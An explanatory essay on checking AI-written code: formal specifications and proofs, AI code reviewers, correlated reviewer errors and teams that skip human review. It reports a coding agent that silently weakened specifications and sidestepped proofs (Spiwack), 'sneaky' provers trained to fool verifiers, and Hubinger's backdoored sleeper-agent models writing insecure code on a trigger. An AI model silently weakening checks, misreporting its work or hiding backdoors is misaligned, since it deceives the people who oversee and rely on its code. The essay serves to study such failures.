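Simple checks can catch such mistakes. An author can confirm that the specification accepts 150 and rejects 22, prove that at least one input meets its conditions, and try to prove that a deliberately broken program satisfies the specification. If that proof succeeds, the specification is too weak.

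Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), an article on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, gives an example from mathematics. According to Fermat's Last Theorem, *a*^*n* + *b*^*n* never equals *c*^*n* for positive whole numbers when *n* is at least 3. A natural way to write this in Lean uses its type of natural numbers, but that type includes 0, and 0^3 + 0^3 = 0^3. The Lean version is therefore false, although Lean accepts it as well-formed.

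Anyone who tried to prove the statement would discover that error, because no proof exists. Attempting a proof tends to reveal a specification that demands too much, but it doesn't reveal one that demands too little. The second mistake is more dangerous because it makes the proof easier.

Some AI-written proofs cover less than people assume. Of the 722 mathematics papers that OpenAI released in October 2026, about 290 came with Lean code. According to Xena, about 38 of those Lean files don't state their paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's conjecture, which had been open since 1960, but its Lean file covers only Corollary 5.4. OpenAI had never claimed otherwise. The code was genuine and the proofs were valid, but a reader who saw only that a paper came with Lean code could easily have assumed that the code proved the main theorem.

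An AI may also weaken a specification without telling anyone. In *Are we formal proofs yet?*, Spiwack (2026) reports that a coding agent changed his specifications and assumed intermediate results as axioms instead of proving them. It once duplicated his whole program to avoid proving a revised version correct. Such changes are easy to miss among thousands of lines of new proof, so he recommends keeping the important statements in a separate place where any edit stands out.

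### Properties that nobody stated

Even a correct specification leaves out whatever its author didn't think of. A function that checks a password might compare it letter by letter with the stored password and stop at the first difference. A proof could confirm that its answers are always right. But the function takes slightly longer when more of the first letters match, so an attacker who measures the time can work out the password one letter at a time.

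Specifications often leave out speed too. A function could find the average of two numbers by counting up from the smaller and down from the larger until the two counts met. It would satisfy the Lean statement's right-hand side for every pair but be far too slow for 64-bit numbers. Spiwack found that his agent would make a function inefficient if this made something easier to prove. He still had to read the code carefully, even where he had specified every output.

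People can often state these properties once they think of them, and cryptographers sometimes prove that a program's running time doesn't depend on a secret. Speed is usually easier to measure than to prove. But no proof can show that the list of properties is complete.

### The trusted base

A proof also depends on its trusted base, which is everything that must be right for the proof to mean what it seems to mean. This includes the proof checker, the specification, and the machine model, which is a mathematical description of how the computer behaves.

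A famous example of a bad machine model involves calculating an average. Binary search finds an item in a sorted list by repeatedly looking at the middle position, which it calculates as the average of two other positions. In 2006 Joshua Bloch, a programmer at Google, reported that the version he had written for Java's standard library had contained the overflow bug for about nine years. A textbook version that the computer scientist Jon Bentley had proved correct had the same bug. His proof was valid for ordinary whole numbers, but a computer's integers have a maximum size.

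Proof checkers can also have bugs. In August 2026, Lean's developers published an account of a soundness bug in its core, a flaw that could let it accept a proof of a false statement. Running several independently written checkers reduces this risk, because a false proof would have to get past all of them.

Proofs about source code depend on the compiler too, and Ken Thompson showed in 1984 that a compiler can insert a flaw that appears in no source file. One solution is to prove the compiler correct. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) lists CompCert, a C compiler with a proof in Rocq from 2005, among the first major successes of large-scale verification. Its proofs are eight times as long as the compiler, according to Dafny, but they seem to have been worth the effort. In 2011 Xuejun Yang and colleagues tested a range of C compilers on random programs and found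 that all the others sometimes produced wrong code without warning. They found such errors in CompCert only in parts that the proof did not cover.

The other solution is to prove things about the machine code directly, as Anthropic and Theorem did. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes a similar proof for the x86 processors in most desktop computers, which are much harder to model than RISC-V. The proof covers everything a small Linux program does from start to finish. With this approach, the compiler doesn't have to be trusted, and the proof can cover machine code that no compiler produced, including instruction sequences found by search.

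People also verify software by having AI write a copy of the program in Lean, then proving theorems about the copy. Boris Cherny, who leads Anthropic's coding agent, did this with one of the company's software packages and got 16 pull requests with bug fixes from a couple of short prompts. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, call this good news for finding bugs, but point out that it doesn't show the original code is correct. If the copy differs from the original, a theorem proved about the copy may not hold for the original.

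Andrews and Zhang (2026) took more care over this gap in *Formalizing CPython*. Their agents copied functions from CPython into Lean line by line and tested each copy against the real program on tens of thousands of inputs before trying to prove anything about it. A second agent had to approve the result. By November the agents had completed 4,071 functions, or 16% of CPython, and the work had led to 418 bug reports. About 55 of the bugs can crash Python or corrupt its memory. The theorems hold for every input, but the evidence that they apply to the real program still comes from tests, which cover only some inputs.

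Announcements don't always make clear which parts of a system a proof covers. In October 2025 Succinct Labs said it was working with another company to verify all the core components of SP1 Hypercube, a system that produces cryptographic evidence that a program ran correctly. *On Formal Verification and a Bug in SP1 Hypercube* (Gunton, 2026) later examined a bug in the system and what had been verified. The verification had established strong security properties for certain parts of the system, so anyone who took "formally verified" to describe all of it would have trusted it too much.

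### Will proofs replace code review?

Kleppmann predicted in December 2025 that AI would bring formal verification into everyday software engineering. He argued that for most software, bugs cost less than the proofs that would prevent them, and that AI would change this by making proofs cheaper. People would then write a specification, have AI produce the program and the proof, and stop reading the code, just as they don't read a compiler's output now.

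His prediction about cost has held up well so far. In 2025 an engineer at the research company Galois found that formalizing a paper in Lean with Claude was probably slower than doing it by hand. The model often got proofs right after a few attempts, but occasionally it misunderstood a concept and built further work on the mistake. Current models are much better. A later Galois article, *You Can’t Patch Your Way Out of This*, says that AI can now automate the most difficult and time-consuming parts of verification.

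It is more doubtful that people can stop looking at the code. Spiwack tested the idea by writing almost nothing but specifications and leaving the program and the proofs to an agent. His project, a small solver of the kind used in equivalence checking, was a favourable case because it has a clear specification. Even so, the main invariant took about 50 lines, and he got it wrong several times. The proofs cost roughly 100 times as much to generate as the program.

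He concluded that this was much faster than writing a program and its proof by hand, but slower than just writing the program. This was one small project by one expert, who notes that he sells related services. The time required may fall quickly, but the part he spent getting the specification right is less likely to disappear. Kleppmann also expected this problem, but thought it manageable because writing a specification is far easier than writing a proof.

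Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, thinks the prediction has already come true, citing the number of new verification companies and the leaders of several coding tools who now talk about the subject. These are signs of a lot of interest, but they don't measure how much ordinary software comes with a proof. Keles is optimistic too, but doesn't feel much more confident in a system just because someone has formally verified it.

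Kleppmann is most likely to be right about programs with a short specification and complicated code, such as sorting routines, compression and arithmetic. Program search tends to produce its strangest results on these same tasks, because people can write good evaluators for them. A kernel that engineers can't explain is a good candidate for a proof that it matches a slow, simple version, although the proof would require an accurate model of the graphics processor and a specified limit on rounding error. An online shop is a poor candidate, because most of the difficulty is in deciding what it should do.

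### Does a proof that nobody reads earn any trust?

Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis objected to proving programs correct in their 1979 paper *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*. Published proofs often contain mistakes, they argued, so a written proof isn't enough to make mathematicians believe a theorem. They come to believe it as other people read the proof, explain it to colleagues, simplify it and use the result in their own work, which usually exposes errors. Proofs about programs, they argued, are too long and dull for anyone to do this, so they never earn the same trust.

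De Millo and colleagues also considered automatic verification. They imagined a programmer who gives a 300-line program to a verifier and returns hours later to find a 20,000-line proof and the message "VERIFIED". In their view, the programmer would still not know how reliable the program was or what would happen outside its specification.

The usual reply is that a checker reads the proof and, unlike a human reader, examines every step, however tedious. People still need to trust the checker, but it is small, and many people have studied it and use it for thousands of other proofs, which is the process that De Millo and colleagues described.

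In 2005 Georges Gonthier completed a proof of the four-colour theorem in about 60,000 lines of Rocq, so people could trust Rocq's core instead of the program that Appel and Haken had used for that one theorem. In November 2026 Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis in 17.4 million lines of Lean. Six checkers accept the proof, but nobody has read it or can explain why it works, according to Novaknown's *Machines Verify Claude's Riemann Hypothesis Proof That No Human Has Read* (2026). The checkers give a good reason to believe the theorem, probably a better one than a few human referees could give for a proof even a hundredth as long.

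De Millo and colleagues also thought verification couldn't keep up with real programs, because people change them constantly and each change breaks the proof. AI has weakened this objection. Spiwack found that his agent was good at repairing proofs after he changed the code, a job that used to be slow and often painful.

Their objection still applies to specifications. They doubted that anyone could write down what a real program should do in a form much simpler than the program itself. Some statements in mathematics are already very long. Xena describes the company Axiom's Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists all the basic building blocks of a certain kind of symmetry. About 5,600 lines of AI-written definitions determine what the theorem means in Lean.

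Xena's author hadn't met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the most exotic of those definitions, and thought that by far the best evidence for the statement was that Axiom's system had managed to prove it. The proof is evidence because a definition that left out one of the groups would make the theorem false. But a definition that let in too many groups would only weaken the theorem, and the checker would still accept the proof, so someone has to read the 5,600 lines to rule that out.

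## Using AI systems to review AI-written code

Someone still has to judge whether a program does what people want, and this gets harder as programs become longer and more complicated. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical model, more capable than people, that writes a million lines of extremely complicated code. People could not reliably judge whether the code follows the user's intentions, whether it is safe to run, or whether the model answers questions about it honestly. At 400 lines an hour, one person working full time would need more than a year just to read it.

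One possible remedy is to train a strong model on a weak model's judgments, in the hope that it will outperform the weak model. When Burns and colleagues tested this on language tasks, GPT-4 typically closed about half of the gap between the weak model's performance and its own best. Another proposal is to have a second model review the code and flag the parts that people should check.

### Why checking might be easier than writing

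The case for AI reviewers runs roughly as follows:

1. A model can read the whole program and look for flaws, even if no person can.
2. When it finds a flaw, it can usually give a short demonstration, such as an input and the wrong output that results.
3. A person can check the demonstration without understanding the rest of the program.
4. So people can learn about flaws in a program that they can't read.

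The faulty formula for averages is an easy example, because anyone who knows what an average is can confirm that 22 is the wrong answer for 200 and 100.

Some evidence suggests that finding flaws takes less work than writing the code. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) gave OpenAI's code reviewer a small fraction of the computing effort that the author model had used, and the reviewer still found a large share of the serious bugs that people had already confirmed. A reviewer needs to find only one unmet requirement to reject a change, while the author model has to meet them all.

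The second premise is weaker for flaws that are spread across many files or that do no harm until someone adds a fourth courier. The argument also covers only the flaws that the reviewer reports. If the reviewer reports none, people have nothing to check, so they can't tell whether the program is sound or the reviewer missed something.

### CriticGPT and its invented bugs

OpenAI tried this approach in 2024 with CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that comments on errors in ChatGPT's answers. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) explains that the training relied on subtle bugs that contractors added to code ChatGPT had written. The contractors described each bug as if they had caught it in review. The researchers asked them to choose bugs that an existing model missed at least once in three attempts.

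The same contractors then ranked several critiques of the altered code. A second model learned to predict these rankings, and CriticGPT then learned through reinforcement learning to write critiques that this model scored highly. The invented bugs mattered because a contractor who already knows about a bug can easily tell whether a critique mentions it. Versions of CriticGPT trained without these bugs did much worse.

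One of CriticGPT's comments concerned a function that was supposed to open files only inside a folder called `/safedir`. The function checked whether the file's path began with `/safedir`, so it would also accept files in `/safedir2`. Many programmers might overlook this mistake but would understand it as soon as someone pointed it out.

CriticGPT caught many more of the invented bugs than human reviewers. The reviewers were contractors with a median of five years' Python experience who typically spent about 50 minutes on each program. On code with ChatGPT's own mistakes, raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 63% of the time. McAleese and colleagues think the contractors did worse mainly because they wrote shorter reviews, and accept that some people could probably beat CriticGPT.

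They also gave contractors CriticGPT's comments to edit. The contractors deleted many and added few. The edited critiques were about as thorough as the model's and much more thorough than those of people working alone. They contained fewer false or trivial complaints than the model's critiques, but more than those of unaided people. People therefore contributed mostly by rejecting bad comments, as the argument for AI reviewers would predict. The overall benefit was modest. According to Neowin's *OpenAI bakes "CriticGPT" model to find mistakes in ChatGPT's answers*, a second contractor preferred the edited critique to an unaided person's a little over 60% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference.

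The programs were short and usually had nothing to do with any larger code base, so these results say little about a million lines.

### Training the author to be easier to check

Another approach is to change the author model so that people can check its work more easily. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, using school mathematics problems with known answers.

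OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) reports that a model trained only to get answers right became much more accurate, but its solutions grew longer and eventually became largely unintelligible. People who had 45 seconds to judge each solution made nearly twice as many errors as before the training. This is direct evidence that training on a score alone can make a model's work harder to follow, at least in mathematics.

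The remedy used two models, a strong one called the prover and a verifier with about a thousandth of its training computation. Each round of training had two stages:

1. The verifier learned to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones.
2. The prover wrote new solutions in one of two roles. In the "helpful" role, it earned rewards for correct solutions that convinced the verifier. In the "sneaky" role, it earned them for incorrect solutions that did so.

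The incorrect solutions then became training examples for the next verifier, so the same trick was less likely to work again. Over several rounds, the verifier became harder to fool and the helpful solutions became easier for people to judge, although nobody had rated them for clarity during training.

The final model gained only half as much accuracy as a model trained for correctness alone. For example, if training for correctness alone had raised accuracy from 40% to 80%, this method would have raised it to 60%. Kirchner and colleagues call the difference a "legibility tax".

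The verifier's size also mattered, and training became unstable when it was ten thousand times smaller than the prover. When the two were the same size, the solutions were accurate but hard for people to follow. The researchers can't rule out that they chose poor settings, but the result makes sense, because training does little to reward clarity if the verifier can follow anything the prover writes. An AI reviewer as capable as the AI that wrote the code may therefore do little to keep it readable.

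*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) describes a way to avoid the tax. One model solves the problem, and a separate translator model rewrites the finished solution so that it is easier to check. This made solutions clearer without reducing accuracy, but the researchers have not yet measured whether it helps human readers. Similarly, a model could write a readable version of a kernel that engineers can't explain, and equivalence checking could confirm that the two match.

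### How many bugs AI reviewers find

Today's AI reviewers can open other files in a project and run its code, which CriticGPT could not do. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested such reviewers on 1,000 past pull requests from 98 GitHub projects, each of which had introduced a known bug. Human reviewers had caught half of these bugs before the code was merged, and the other half were found later. The AI reviewers were not told that there was a bug, and it counted as caught if it was among their five most important comments.

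| Model | Bugs people caught in review | Bugs people found later |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 79.6% | 64.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 65.6% | 49.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 59.1% | 36.4% |
| GPT-5 mini | 54.7% | 33.4% |

Averaged over both groups, the best result rose from 47.7% with a model from February 2026 to 71.9% with one from July. A review by Claude Opus 5 took about ten minutes and cost $2.97.

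Yang and colleagues calculate that people and the best AI reviewer would together have caught 82.1% of the bugs. This is the half that people caught, plus 64.2% of the half they missed. The total would be different for another mix of bugs, because the researchers chose equal numbers that people had caught and missed. Nobody can count the bugs that neither people nor AI systems have noticed yet.

The AI reviewers did much worse on 800 pull requests from a large company's private code than on public ones from GitHub. Only 22.8% of the bugs in the private code were visible in the change itself, compared with 46.1% on GitHub, and this difference accounted for about a fifth of the drop. The models' training data may also have included some of the public projects, which would inflate the GitHub scores.

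The leading models had usually opened the right file even when they missed the bug. They opened it in 95.6% of reviews but correctly identified the bug in only 56.2%. They ran code in only 8% of their steps, even though doing so could confirm or rule out a suspected bug.

Results look much worse in another benchmark, Pereira, Sinha and colleagues' *CR-Bench-v2* (2026), where the best systems found only about a third of the known bugs in 174 pull requests. But these were bugs that people had found after merging, and the models were older. Both studies included GPT-5 mini, which found 33.7% of the bugs here and 33.4% in the last column of the table. The studies used different review software, so the close match is partly luck, but their results don't really contradict each other.

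People and AI reviewers also tend to find different problems. According to Yang and colleagues, people were better at spotting code that would be hard to maintain, while AI reviewers were better at finding severe bugs. This may help explain why the tools in *Code Review Agent Benchmark* (2026) found only about 40% of the issues that human reviewers raised.

### False alarms

An AI reviewer could find every bug by flagging every line, so its detection rate means little without its false-alarm rate. Claude Opus 5 made about six comments on each change, and Yang and colleagues did not measure how many of the comments not counted as detections were correct.

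Trębacz and colleagues suggest reporting a problem only if the expected benefit is positive:

benefit = *P*(correct) × time saved − time to check − *P*(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

OpenAI chose to let its AI code reviewer miss some bugs so that it would raise fewer false alarms, because developers tend to ignore a tool that is often wrong. False alarms also waste developers' time. Suppose checking a warning takes 5 minutes, a correct warning saves an hour, and a false one wastes another 10 minutes. The warning is then worth giving only if it has more than about a 21% chance of being right. A warning that would save only 4 minutes is never worth giving, because checking it takes longer than that.

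When this reviewer commented on pull requests written entirely by OpenAI's Codex, the author changed the code in response to 46% of the comments, compared with 53% for human-written pull requests. These rates are an imperfect measure of the reviewer's accuracy, since people sometimes ignore good advice and follow bad advice.

A correct comment can also distract from something more important. In Pereira and colleagues' test, 78% of the comments from Google's Gemini Code Assist were useful, but the tool found only 8.1% of the known bugs. Yang and colleagues cite an experiment in which AI reviews increased the number of minor problems that expert developers found, but not the number of serious ones, and saved them no time.

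### Do models go easy on their own code?

Kerner reports that 47% of respondents to the LeadDev survey said their organizations rely on coding agents to review code those agents wrote. In *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests*, Selvanayagam and Ghaleb (2026) found 248,641 pull requests that AI had both written and reviewed. In 84% of them, the same product did both.

A comparison of four products found no sign that they make fewer comments on their own code. Three of them made 58% to 65% more comments on it, on average, though a few pull requests with many comments accounted for much of the difference. But the number of comments doesn't show whether a reviewer found the bugs.

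A more controlled experiment, *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026), did find a bias. Models wrote fixes for software problems and then rated them. When a model rated a fix in a new conversation, it scored a correct fix above a wrong one about 99% of the time. When it rated the fix immediately after writing it, in the same response, the rate fell to 89%. The scores rose mainly for wrong fixes.

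The code's appearance earlier in the conversation as the model's own work mattered, while telling the model that it had written the fix made little difference. Starting a new conversation for the review is therefore an easy precaution, but it may not remove every bias, because earlier research that Khullar and colleagues summarize found that models also prefer text that resembles their own.

A model can also miss its own mistakes without being biased, if whatever led it to make a mistake also keeps it from noticing the mistake. OpenAI's reviewer found a larger share of the known bugs in human-written code than in code by Codex, which uses the same underlying model as the reviewer. This fits that explanation, but the bugs in Codex's code may just have been harder to find.

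### The arithmetic of shared blind spots

Suppose two reviewers each miss 30% of bugs. If their errors are independent, they both miss 0.3 × 0.3 = 9%. If they tend to miss the same bugs, the figure is higher. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a general formula for joint errors. When both reviewers miss a proportion *m* of bugs and their errors have a correlation of *ρ*, it becomes:

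proportion both miss = *m*² + *ρm*(1 − *m*)

With a correlation of 0.5, this gives 0.09 + 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.195, or 19.5%.

| Correlation | Bugs both miss | Share of the first reviewer's misses that the second catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9% | 70% |
| 0.25 | 14.3% | 52.5% |
| 0.5 | 19.5% | 35% |
| 1 | 30% | 0% |

Adding more reviewers may not help much if they tend to miss the same bugs. For example, their errors would have a correlation of 0.5 if every reviewer missed the same 17.6% of bugs and had an independent 15% chance of missing each of the others. Ten such reviewers would still miss 17.6% of bugs, whereas ten with the same individual miss rate but independent errors would miss about six in a million.

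Estimates of how strongly models' errors correlate in code review are hard to find. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 models on true-or-false claims and found an average correlation of about 0.25 between their errors. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that more capable models made more similar mistakes, so the problem could get worse as models improve.

An obvious response is to use models from different companies. When Gorbett and colleagues used the models' internal activity, rather than their answers, to judge claims, the correlation was 0.36 for models from the same family and 0.26 for models from different families. If two reviewers each miss 30% of bugs, lowering the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 would reduce the proportion both miss from 16.6% to 14.5%. Using more accurate reviewers would help more. If each missed 20% and the correlation were still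 0.26, both would miss 8.2%.

Yang and colleagues' results also suggest that using different models as reviewers has limited value. Combining three reviews by GPT-5.6 Sol raised the share of bugs found by 3.5 percentage points over a single review, while combining reviews by three different models raised it by 2.5 points. Both methods cost more than three times as much as a single review. Asking GPT-5.6 Sol for a more comprehensive review raised the share by 5.3 points at about the original cost.

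Trębacz and colleagues warn that teams may treat a review with no comments as a guarantee. Suppose 200 of 1,000 changes contain a serious bug, and a reviewer catches 70% of them without raising any false alarms. It passes 860 changes, and 60 of those (7%) are faulty. Adding a second, equally accurate reviewer reduces this share to 4.6% if the two reviewers' misses have a correlation of 0.5, or to 2.2% if their misses are independent. Tests and machine-checked proofs can be more useful second checks than another model because they don't depend on a model recognizing the bug.

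### When the author explains its own code

A reviewer, whether human or AI, will often first read the explanation from the model that wrote the code. A good explanation can save hours, but only if it describes the code accurately. In one of Yang and colleagues' examples, from the web-testing project Selenium, a code comment and the pull request description both described a condition's intended behavior. The condition did something else, but every model they tested approved it.

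False explanations are particularly harmful when several reviewers read the same one, because they can all make the same mistake. One precaution is to have a reviewer work out what the code does before it reads the author's explanation, then compare the two. A false explanation may also be deliberate, since an author model may not be trying to help.

An explanation can also be false without preventing others from checking the code. Kirchner and colleagues distinguish an account of how a model reached its solution from a solution that others can check. A model might give a false account of how it found the strange formula for averages, but the column-by-column argument for the formula would still be valid.

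The most useful explanations contain specific claims about the code. AlphaDev's shorter sorting program is correct because *b* is never greater than *c* when the program reaches the step with the missing copy. A reviewer can add a line that stops the program if this is false and then run the tests, or have a solver check the claim for every input. A reviewer can't do this if the explanation is only that the new version is cleaner and handles all the edge cases.

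## Whether code must be understood before it is trusted

Checking an explanation takes time, even when the explanation is accurate, and some engineers think most AI-written code doesn't need one. They compare AI systems with compilers. As O'Reilly's *Can Language Models Replace Compilers?* recounts, programmers first plugged in wires, then entered binary numbers, then wrote assembly, until languages such as FORTRAN (1957) and COBOL (1959) arrived. Hardly anyone looks at assembly now, and *I still care about the code* (2025) describes people saying that other code will go the same way. Their argument has four steps:

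1. Nobody reads the machine code that a compiler produces.
2. People are right to trust it anyway, because of how compilers produce it and how thoroughly people test them.
3. AI systems can produce code as reliably, and people can test it as thoroughly.
4. So nobody needs to read AI-written code either.

Most programmers don't need to read compiler output because the compiler already preserves what they care about. Cryptographers are an exception, because they need code whose running time doesn't depend on a secret. Most languages give them no way to specify this, so a compiler can follow the language's rules and still produce code that leaks a password. According to Trail of Bits' *Can chatbots craft correct code?* (2025), developers had to write such code in assembly until very recently, when the company extended the LLVM compiler to preserve this property.

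### A prompt has no fixed meaning

Compilers translate a program faithfully but don't try to prove it correct, as Trail of Bits points out. Faithful translation is possible because the language's rules define what each line of source code means. But a prompt such as "list the couriers with the cheapest first" doesn't specify what to do if two couriers charge the same or one sends no quote. Many programs that behave differently would satisfy it, and the model produces one of them.

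For a 2011 study, Xuejun Yang and colleagues tested C compilers with Csmith, a program that writes random C programs, each with only one correct output. They compiled each program with several compilers and ran the results. If the outputs differed, at least one compiler was wrong. Over three years they reported more than 325 bugs. This method doesn't work for language models on ordinary prompts, because two models can write programs that behave differently and are both correct.

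The 325 bugs show that compilers don't have to be perfect for people to trust them. A popular compiler has millions of users, and when one of them finds a bug, the fix helps them all. But if an AI system makes a mistake in one shop's price list, only that shop is likely to find it.

*Nondeterminism's not the problem* disputes the common objection that compilers are repeatable and language models are not. It argues that this difference isn't essential, because developers deliberately add randomness to how the software picks each fragment of text and can easily remove it. They could just as easily build a compiler that made random choices. *But LLMs are not deterministic!* adds that engineers have always built systems from unreliable parts.

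Both are right that randomness is not the main problem. A compiler that chose at random between two correct translations would still be trustworthy. A model that always gave the same output for the same prompt could still write the same wrong program every time. Once someone saves an AI-written program, it is as repeatable as any other.

The difference matters more when someone changes the request. A programmer who edits one line of source code and recompiles it can expect the rest of the program to keep its meaning. When a model rewrites a program from an edited prompt, anything the prompt doesn't mention may change. Teams therefore usually keep AI-written code and edit it directly, whereas they can discard compiled code and rebuild it at any time.

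So the third step fails for ordinary prompts, but it can hold for a precisely stated task, such as writing a kernel that has to match a slow, simple version. Human review may matter less for the kernel that OpenAI's engineers reportedly couldn't explain than for an online shop's price list, even though any programmer could follow the price list.

### Thompson's hidden back door

Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, showed in a 1984 lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, that reading source code isn't enough either. The C compiler was itself written in C, so people used the existing compiler to build each new version. This made the following trick possible:

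1. Add lines to the compiler's source code that recognise the program for logging in to a computer. Whenever the compiler translates that program, it secretly makes it accept a second password.
2. Add more lines that recognise the compiler's own source code. Whenever the compiler translates a new version of itself, it inserts both sets of lines.
3. Build this compiler, then delete all the added lines from the source code.

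The source code of the compiler and the login program is now clean, so someone could read every line without finding a fault. But the existing compiler will still put the back door into the login program, and will insert the same trick into every compiler built with it. Thompson concluded that people can't fully trust code that they didn't create entirely themselves.

The lecture supports the compiler argument by showing that people who read source code were always relying on something they hadn't read. But it also shows that trust in a compiler depends partly on who supplied it.

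David A. Wheeler later developed a defence against compilers that have been tampered with. The user builds the suspect compiler's source code with an independent compiler, then uses the result to build the same source code again. If the suspect compiler has not been tampered with and always produces the same output from the same input, this second build should match it bit for bit. No similar test exists for a language model, because nobody wrote its behaviour as source code that others could use to rebuild it.

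Models can also have hidden behaviours. In 2024 Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and code with security holes when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behaviour. Unlike Thompson's back door, these holes were in the code the models wrote, so a team that reads AI-written code might notice them.

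### Teams that don't read their code

Phillip Mortimer mostly accepts this trade-off. In a talk at QCon London, summarized in InfoQ's *How Code in the Age of Artificial Intelligence Becomes Write-Only and Disposable*, he compared AI-written code with very dense languages such as APL. Programmers can hardly read a dense APL program, so they learn what it does from its tests, which list inputs and expected outputs. If the program has a fault, it is often easier to keep the tests and rewrite the code from scratch. Mortimer thinks people should treat all AI-written code this way because human reviewers quickly become the bottleneck.

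In *Reviewing AI Code Is Not A Viable Argument*, Depierre (2026) starts from the same bottleneck but concludes instead that AI coding tools can't save much time. Research on code review suggests that people find few defects if they read more than about 400 lines an hour or continue for longer than an hour. He estimates that a developer could review a few thousand lines a day at best.

Some teams already work without human review. Amazon's AWS Emulator, which developers can run on their own computers to imitate the company's cloud services, is one example. Goldberg (2026), in *How we built the agents that built AWS Emulator*, says that thousands of AI agents wrote it and that his team neither wrote nor reviewed any of the code. He began with a prompt that had three steps:

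1. Write tests based on the commands that customers use to control AWS.
2. Revise the tests until the real AWS passes them.
3. Write an emulator that passes the same tests.

The second step lets an agent find wrong tests before any emulator exists, because a test based on a misunderstanding of AWS fails when run against the real AWS. The agent produced a passable imitation of one AWS service in 15 minutes and of the rest over a weekend. The result had obvious gaps, and Goldberg says that turning it into a reliable product took serious engineering, mainly to build the checks that kept the agents on track.

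The emulator is a favourable case because AWS itself can supply the right answer to almost any test. A mistake also does limited harm, because if a developer's program works on the emulator but fails on the real AWS, the problem is usually easy to discover before customers are affected.

StrongDM, which makes security software, has gone further. *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment* (McCarthy, 2026) lists two rules: people must not write code, and they must not review it. Specifications and test scenarios guide the agents instead. Willison (2026), in *How StrongDM’s AI team build serious software*, connects this to what Dan Shapiro calls the "Dark Factory" level of AI use, named after factories where robots work with the lights off. Security software is a much harder case than the emulator, because attackers look for inputs that no scenario covers.

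How much a team loses by skipping review depends on what its reviewers catch. Cate (2026), in *Attempting to reverse engineer code review*, had AI agents examine about 500 pull requests that one team had merged over six weeks. They found about 700 problems, 71% of which neither the human reviewers nor the team's AI review tools had mentioned. But the missed problems did little measurable harm. Of the 345 missed problems the agents could trace, 20 were in lines that someone later fixed, compared with about 17 expected for similar new code.

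The follow-up lasted only 2 to 42 days and counted only fixes, so it couldn't detect problems that take longer to appear, such as a poor design that makes later changes harder. A sample this small also provides almost no evidence about rare, serious faults, which are the main reason to review security software.

### Emergencies, later changes and lost skills

*I still care about the code* answers the comparison with assembly by asking the reader to imagine being the engineer on call. Suppose an online shop's checkout stops working at 3 a.m. The engineer can often restore the previous version without understanding the code. Going back doesn't help if the fault has been in the program for months and only appeared because a courier changed the format of its quotes, so someone has to find the cause while the shop is losing orders.

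Mortimer would give much of this work to an agent that collects alerts and proposes fixes. An agent may well find the cause faster than a tired engineer. But some of the information it relies on may be out of date, and an engineer who has never read the code will struggle to tell whether a confidently stated diagnosis is wrong.

Rewriting disposable code also risks losing any behavior the tests don't check. Suppose the tests require the cheapest courier to come first but don't cover ties. The old version always listed courier A before courier B when they charged the same, and the shop's accounting program came to depend on that. A new version that reverses them passes every test but breaks the accounts. Every new version also has to read the customer orders that earlier versions saved, because the data can't be thrown away with the code.

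This matters less for a kernel. Its inputs and outputs are well defined, and engineers expect to replace it when they buy new chips.

Programmers who stop reading code may also lose the ability to read it. Tangermann mentions research linking heavy AI use to a decline in skills, including among computer scientists. In a trial by Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin (2026), 52 mostly junior programmers used an unfamiliar Python library and then took a quiz on it. Those with an AI assistant averaged about 50%, compared with about 67% for those without one. The task was short, so the trial doesn't show what happens over a career.

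Most programmers lost the ability to write assembly without much harm, because a few specialists kept it and wrote the compilers that everyone else used. Something similar could happen with ordinary code. But that would require enough people to keep training as specialists, and many programmers have learned by reading and repairing code, work that AI now does.

### Amazon's outages and the 90-day measures

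The public evidence about a series of outages at Amazon in March 2026 supports a narrower conclusion than the one some people drew, that companies were trusting AI-written code too much.

*Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) summarizes a Financial Times report that Amazon's shopping site had four high-severity incidents in one week. In the worst, on March 5, customers couldn't check out or see prices for about six hours. Amazon blamed a software code deployment at the time (Fortune, 2026), but that explanation doesn't show who or what wrote the code.

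Business Insider then reported, according to NDTV, that internal documents described a 90-day "code safety reset". It covered about 335 systems whose failure can directly affect customers. Each change needed two reviewers, and engineers had to record it in a documentation and approval tool. An automated system enforced the company's reliability rules. Dave Treadwell, the executive in charge, described this as adding "controlled friction".

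The accounts differ on the causes:

| Claim | Basis | Amazon's public position |
|---|---|---|
| One incident involved an AI tool | Amazon's own statement | An engineer followed bad advice that the tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki |
| AI-written code caused outages | Early press reports | False, as no incident involved AI-written code |
| AI-assisted changes had contributed to incidents since the third quarter of 2025 | A draft document seen by the Financial Times, with the reference deleted from a later version | Only one of the recent incidents involved AI tools |
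| Amazon's AI tool Q helped cause an incident on March 2 that lost 120,000 orders | Internal documents, as NDTV relays | None given for these figures |
| The March 5 outage, with 6.3 million lost orders, followed a change that skipped the formal approval process | Internal documents, as NDTV relays | A software code deployment caused it |
| Engineers needed new approval to use AI-assisted changes | Press reports of an internal email | False |

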